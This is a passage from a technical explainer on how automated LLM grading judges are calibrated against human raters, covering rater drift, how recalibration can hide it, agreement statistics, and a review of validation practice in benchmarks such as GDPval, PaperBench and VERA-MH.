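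Inconsistent raters can shift results in one direction, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of the kind developers use to train models on human feedback. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of those verdicts would have changed by chance, because removing raters leaves fewer ratings per prompt. Still, a rating firm that tightened its quality filter could shift a calibration by more than the 0.3 points in the example, even if no rater changed how they rate.

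Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater might be consistent, so asking them to rate the same responses again would not reveal the difference. Replacing some of the raters would then change what the scores measure.

Neither paper measures drift, so a company cannot use their figures to predict how much its raters' standards will change in a year. Three days is too short to show a slow change, and removing inconsistent raters shows the effect of choosing different people rather than the effect of time.

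Three other changes are specific to AI output or more likely with it, and the exam studies give no estimate of their size. One is a change in who votes on public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena. A comparison between two answers can shift if the new voters want different things, but not if they are just stricter about both answers. If programmers prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and everyone else is evenly split, A wins 54% of votes when programmers are a fifth of the voters and 58% when they are two fifths. A judge calibrated to the earlier votes would underestimate A's later share, although neither model has changed.

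Raters may also use AI tools to produce their ratings. Suppose people would give the anchors an average of 3.7 and the judge gives 3.0, but 40% of the supposedly human ratings come from a model that scores like the judge. The recorded average is then 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.42. Prediction-powered inference would report 3.42 instead of 3.7, and the judge would seem to agree with people more closely than it does. This is harder to catch than ordinary drift, because a team is unlikely to investigate when agreement improves.

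Finally, raters' expectations may rise as models get better. If an answer that earned a 4 last year now seems ordinary and gets a 3.7, a chatbot that has improved by 0.3 points will get the same score as before. Trend scoring would reveal this change in the raters' standards.

### How recalibration can hide the change

Li's frozen-anchor test can't detect changes in the raters, because its human ratings never change. If the raters become 0.3 points stricter and the team rewrites the judge's prompt to match them, the test will correctly detect that the judge has changed, even though the judge now agrees with the raters better than it did with the old prompt. A team that treats every detected change as an error would then restore the old prompt and make the scores worse by the raters' current standard.

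Regular recalibration on new ratings keeps the scores in line with the raters' current standard, but it can also hide how far that standard has moved. Suppose the raters get 0.1 points stricter every quarter and the team refits the map each time. A least-squares fit always leaves an average residual of zero on its own anchors, so the team can't detect the shift from that average. After a year, the offset has fallen from 1.10 to 0.70 and the chatbot's reported average from 3.7 to 3.3, with no change in its answers. If the team overwrites the old coefficients, it has no record that the decline came from the raters.

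The problem gets worse if the team also adjusts the raters to the judge, for example by showing them its scores or retraining anyone who disagrees with it too often. Judge and raters can then drift together while their agreement stays high. Agreement among the raters doesn't rule out drift either, because they can move closer together while their average shifts. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) tracked essay raters over five periods while their leaders received feedback on severity. The raters moved towards the group's average, although a controlled comparison did not show that the feedback was responsible.

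Some statistical models are set up in a way that hides a change shared by all graders. *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* describes an analysis that set the centre of the severity scale to zero in each of three exam administrations, so each grader's severity was measured relative to the other graders. If all the graders became stricter by the same amount, their severity scores would stay the same. Without some other link between the exams, the lower marks would show up in the model as weaker candidates or harder tasks.

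### The old standard or the new one

If the raters' standards have changed, the team has to decide whether to calibrate the grader to the old ratings or the new ones. Zhang and Yang argue that replacing a judge changes the measuring instrument but doesn't necessarily change the standard. This distinction is less clear with human raters, because their ratings are a measuring instrument but also part of what the company wants to measure if the product is meant to please people.

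A fixed standard makes comparison over time possible. *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English* explains that England uses the exams pupils take at 16 to monitor national standards, compare schools and select pupils for further education, so a grade has to represent the same standard each year. Examiners study scripts from earlier years before they set the grade boundaries. A company that wants to know whether this year's chatbot is better than last year's also needs a fixed standard. So does a company that promised a client an average rating of at least 3.5, because stricter raters could put it in breach of contract even if quality hadn't fallen.

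A current standard is better for deciding what to release now. If customers expect more in December than they did in January, an average of 3.7 by January's standard doesn't show that the answers are good enough. But raters may have become stricter even if customers haven't, because they are tired or learned a different habit in training. Baird and colleagues cite evidence that markers' severity depended on their training group even when a central examiner had set the correct marks for the check scripts. Before adopting the new ratings as the target, the company should look for the same change among its customers, for example in complaints about answers of a similar quality.

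The choice should also depend on what the rubric measures. Whether a reply states the refund policy correctly doesn't depend on raters' tastes, so if those ratings change, one group of raters is probably wrong. For tone or overall satisfaction, current raters' views are usually the relevant ones.

A team can keep both standards by converting between them. If December's raters score January's answers 0.3 points lower on average than January's raters did, adding 0.3 to a December rating converts it to the old scale. With about 200 re-rated answers and the same spread of 0.7, this conversion has a standard error of 0.05. If each year were linked only to the year before, the standard error would grow to about 0.11 after five years, so it is better to re-rate the original answers each year.

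Adding a single number to the new ratings works only if the change is roughly uniform. If the new raters mark down long answers more than short ones, adding 0.3 to every rating would overrate the short answers and underrate the long ones. The team can check whether old and new ratings of the same answers correlate less than two ratings from the same period. If they do, the raters now value different things, and the team has to re-rate the old answers it wants to compare.

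## What published grader validations report about their anchors

Developers who publish a benchmark with an automated grader often check the grader by having people rate some of the same work. Most of the developers below measure how closely the grader's raw scores agree with the human ratings and, if the agreement looks good enough, use those scores without fitting a calibration map. The two assumptions matter as much here as they do for a fitted map, because scores that agree with human ratings on one set of answers may not agree on another.

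These validation reports show whether the developers checked the assumptions, but not how large the error is if an assumption fails. Measuring that error would require human ratings of the later systems. An assumption may still hold even if a report gives no information about it.

Five cases cover a range of practice:

- GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a judge that decides whether a model's work is better than a professional's.
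- PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, use a judge that passes or fails each item on a long checklist.
- VERA-MH rates how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared its judge with clinicians.
- *MirrorBench* (2026) measures how human-like simulated chatbot users are.
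- *BLUEX v2* (2026) grades open-ended answers to Brazilian university entrance exams.

The reports on the first three do not date the human ratings, so the table gives each report's publication month as the latest possible date.

| Study | Items people rated | Source of the items | Raters | Agreement | Latest date | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 of the 220 public tasks | Seven models | Professionals in each occupation | People 70.8%, judge 65.7% | October 2025 | None reported |
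| Starace and colleagues | Partial replications of five papers | Written from scratch or adapted from the papers' own code | Experts, number not stated | Judge F1 0.83, none given for people | April 2025 | Published test set for new judges |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations | GPT-4o, GPT-5.0, Gemini 3 Pro | Six clinicians, three per conversation | People α 0.77, judge α 0.81 | February 2026 | Four judges compared, later versions still to do |
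| *MirrorBench* | 100 conversations per metric, stratified by judge score and length | Simulated users | Blinded experts | Judge ρ 0.53–0.70 in the wider check | January 2026 | Wider check on three datasets and three models |
| *BLUEX v2* | Answers to 11 subquestions, giving 200 verdicts | Five models | Two reviewers | People κ 0.82, judge κ 0.69 and 0.64 | June 2026 | One check covering five models |

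### Choosing the anchors

GDPval's anchors match the grader's intended use most closely. OpenAI offers the grader only for the 220 public tasks, and the anchors come from those same tasks, so the systems being graded can change but the mix of tasks cannot. The validation left out 12 tasks that the judge could not grade reliably, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Leaving them out doesn't make the anchors less representative, because OpenAI marks the same 12 as ungradable in the public service.

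PaperBench's anchors are less representative of deployment. Agents are not allowed to look at the original authors' code, but some of the anchors are adapted from it. Starace and colleagues don't explain this choice, but it probably provides more passing items. The best agent in their main experiment earned only 21% of the available credit, so anchors taken from agents alone would have contained few passes.

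The judge's accuracy also varied with the type of checklist item. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of true passes that it finds), was 0.94 for items about matching the paper's results but 0.72 for items about writing the right code. In deployment, the best agent passed 35.4% of the code items, 1.8% of the items about running the code and 0.7% of the items about results. Nearly all its credit therefore came from the type of item on which the judge is least accurate, so the overall F1 of 0.83 overstates how reliable the agent's score is.

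Bentley and colleagues deliberately included many users at high risk, to cover a range of situations and ways of disclosing suicidal thoughts. This is a good way to test whether the judge recognises dangerous replies. The anchors resemble the benchmark, which simulates similar users, but not ordinary chatbot traffic, where suicide risk is much rarer. The researchers recommend testing on data with more realistic rates of risk.

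*MirrorBench* stratified its anchors by judge score and conversation length, which helps them cover the range of both. But if rare scores are more common among the anchors than in deployment, the judge's correlation with human ratings may look too high.

Developers can also borrow anchors from another benchmark. *Rubricon* (2026), which generates grading rubrics automatically, tested its judge on over 3,400 borrowed response-criterion pairs that experts had labelled. Anchors like these suit its stated purpose, which was to measure the judge's accuracy separately from the quality of the generated rubrics. But experts wrote all the borrowed criteria, whereas in use the judge applies criteria that a model wrote. Those may be vaguer, and these anchors would not show how the judge handles vague criteria.

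### Reading the agreement figures

The figures in the table use different definitions, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a better judge. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *BLUEX v2*, the judge gave the same verdict as the first reviewer 89.5% of the time. The κ of 0.69 implies that about 66% of verdicts would have matched by chance. VERA-MH uses Krippendorff's α, which also corrects for chance agreement and allows for more than two raters.

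GDPval's measure has no such correction. It scores each verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and then computes

agreement = average of 1 − |human verdict − judge's verdict|

Choosing 0 or 1 by coin flip would give 50% agreement, so the judge's 65.7% is only 15.7 points above chance, and the 70.8% between people is only 20.8 points above it.

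Even a useless judge can agree often with experts when the model being graded is weak. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose the professional would reach 87.5% agreement, minus half the share of ties. For Claude Opus 4.1, which equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, the same judge's agreement could be as low as 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, both between people and between people and the judge. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the judge is no worse.

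Several developers treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, argues that nobody can reasonably expect a judge to agree with raters more than they agree with each other. This is wrong if raters share an opinion and differ only through random error. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.6, a judge that always gave the shared opinion would correlate at √0.6 = 0.77 with each rater and at 0.90 with the average of three. A judge that reaches the human figure may therefore still have room to improve.

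Measured agreement also depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with a majority, since a majority vote removes some individual errors. VERA-MH's judge had an α of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, α across all the raters was 0.76. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which grades financial reports, the majority verdicts of three models and three experts agreed with a κ of 0.81, while individual models and experts agreed with an average κ of 0.69.

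### VERA-MH and the chatbots that came later

VERA-MH has the most detailed validation of the five, and its developers have since used it on newer chatbots. The validation used 90 conversations, 30 per chatbot, in which other language models played users based on ten profiles written by clinicians. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it, using four possible ratings for each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help.

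To monitor rater drift, Bentley and colleagues computed agreement among the six clinicians after each batch of 30 conversations. It was 0.81 for the first batch, 0.78 for the first two together and 0.77 for all three. The clinicians received feedback during the study, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much drift would have occurred without it. This check would miss a change in strictness that all six clinicians shared.

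The validation tests fairly well whether agreement holds when the judge model changes. Four judge models rated the same conversations, and their agreement with the clinicians' consensus ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. However, these figures apply only to the conversations in the validation.

In May 2026, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, published ratings of four chatbots and cited the earlier validation as grounds for trusting the judge. Much had changed in the meantime:

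| | Validation | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | GPT-4o, GPT-5.0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Grok 4 |
| User profiles | 10 | 100 |
| Conversations per chatbot | 30 | 200 |
| Maximum length | 20 turns or 4,000 words | 30 turns |
| Judge's questions | 30 | Up to 35 |

Applying the old agreement figures to the new ratings depends mainly on the representative-anchor assumption, which here means that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 100 kinds of user as it made on GPT-4o's replies to ten. It also depends on stationarity, because the judge's questions changed and, as Belli and colleagues warn, the closed judge models may have changed too. Even the one chatbot in both columns may not be the same model, because of Google's redirect in March 2026.

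The validation results give reason to doubt that agreement will be as high for newer chatbots. With GPT-4o as the judge, α was 0.92 for GPT-4o's conversations (95% interval 0.87–0.96) but 0.71 for Gemini 3's (0.59–0.81). The judge's preference for its own model probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the other three judges showed a similar pattern. Bentley and colleagues report that in practice sessions, ratings were less consistent for chatbots with longer, more complex replies. If the newer chatbots write that way, 0.71 is a better guide to agreement on their conversations than the overall 0.81.

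But a lower κ or α does not always mean that the judge makes more errors. Suppose a judge labels 90% of good items and 90% of bad items correctly. Its κ is 0.80 when half the items are good and 0.59 when 90% are, although its error rates are the same. Anyone who repeats a validation on a new chatbot should therefore report the judge's error rates as well as κ or α.

Errors that cancel among the anchors may not cancel for a new chatbot either. GPT-4o rated severity more harshly than the consensus in 6.6% of cases and more leniently in another 6.6%. If a judge catches 80% of harmful behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, roughly in line with the study's figures, its errors cancel when 20% of ratings should be "harmful", and it reports exactly 20%. For a safer chatbot with a true rate of 5%, the same judge reports 8.75%, nearly twice the correct figure. The clinicians' ratings are public,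 so anyone could estimate the error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction, but only for the three original chatbots.

Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to an earlier version of the benchmark, and they call validating later releases an important next step.

### New systems and new judges in other benchmarks

GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own responses. Their agreement measure ignores the direction of errors, so it can't show how many extra wins such favouritism would give those models. They recommend human experts over the automated grader.

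*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a similar weakness. People and three judge models graded 200 rubric items on responses from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Opus 4.5 then judged all runs, including its own.

PaperBench's anchors are public, so anyone can test a new judge on them without paying for more human grading. Starace and colleagues used them to compare five models before choosing o3-mini. But the anchors cannot show how a judge would grade a style of submission that first appears with a later agent.

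The source of the graded work may also change right after calibration. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) describes an automated grader calibrated on papers that people had marked. Its total mark came within 10% of the human mark, and the researchers then used it to grade projects made by AI models. The 10% margin applies to those projects only if the grader marks them the same way it marked the papers.

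Some validations make claims about future systems that their statistics cannot support. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between judge and human scores and describes the judge as suitable for tracking progress across model generations. Spearman's ρ measures how similarly the judge and the humans order the same items. It would be the same if the judge scored every item a point too high, so it can't rule out that the judge is more lenient with the next generation. *BLUEX v2* found its judge slightly lenient and describes this as better than being too harsh for a benchmark that ranks models. But leniency can change the ranking if the judge is more lenient with some models than with others.

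*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested for this difference. Three people rated a random subsample of the submissions, and the study compared their average rating with the judge's for each family of models.

| Family | Judge | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |

GPT leads Claude by 0.29 points in the judge's scores and by 0.12 in the human ratings, though some of the difference may be noise. Because the subsample was random, the researchers could correct each family's average judge score by subtracting the gap between the judge's average and the human average in the subsample, much as in prediction-powered inference. They have no such gap for a third family, and the gaps measured for GPT and Claude may not fit the next model from either family.
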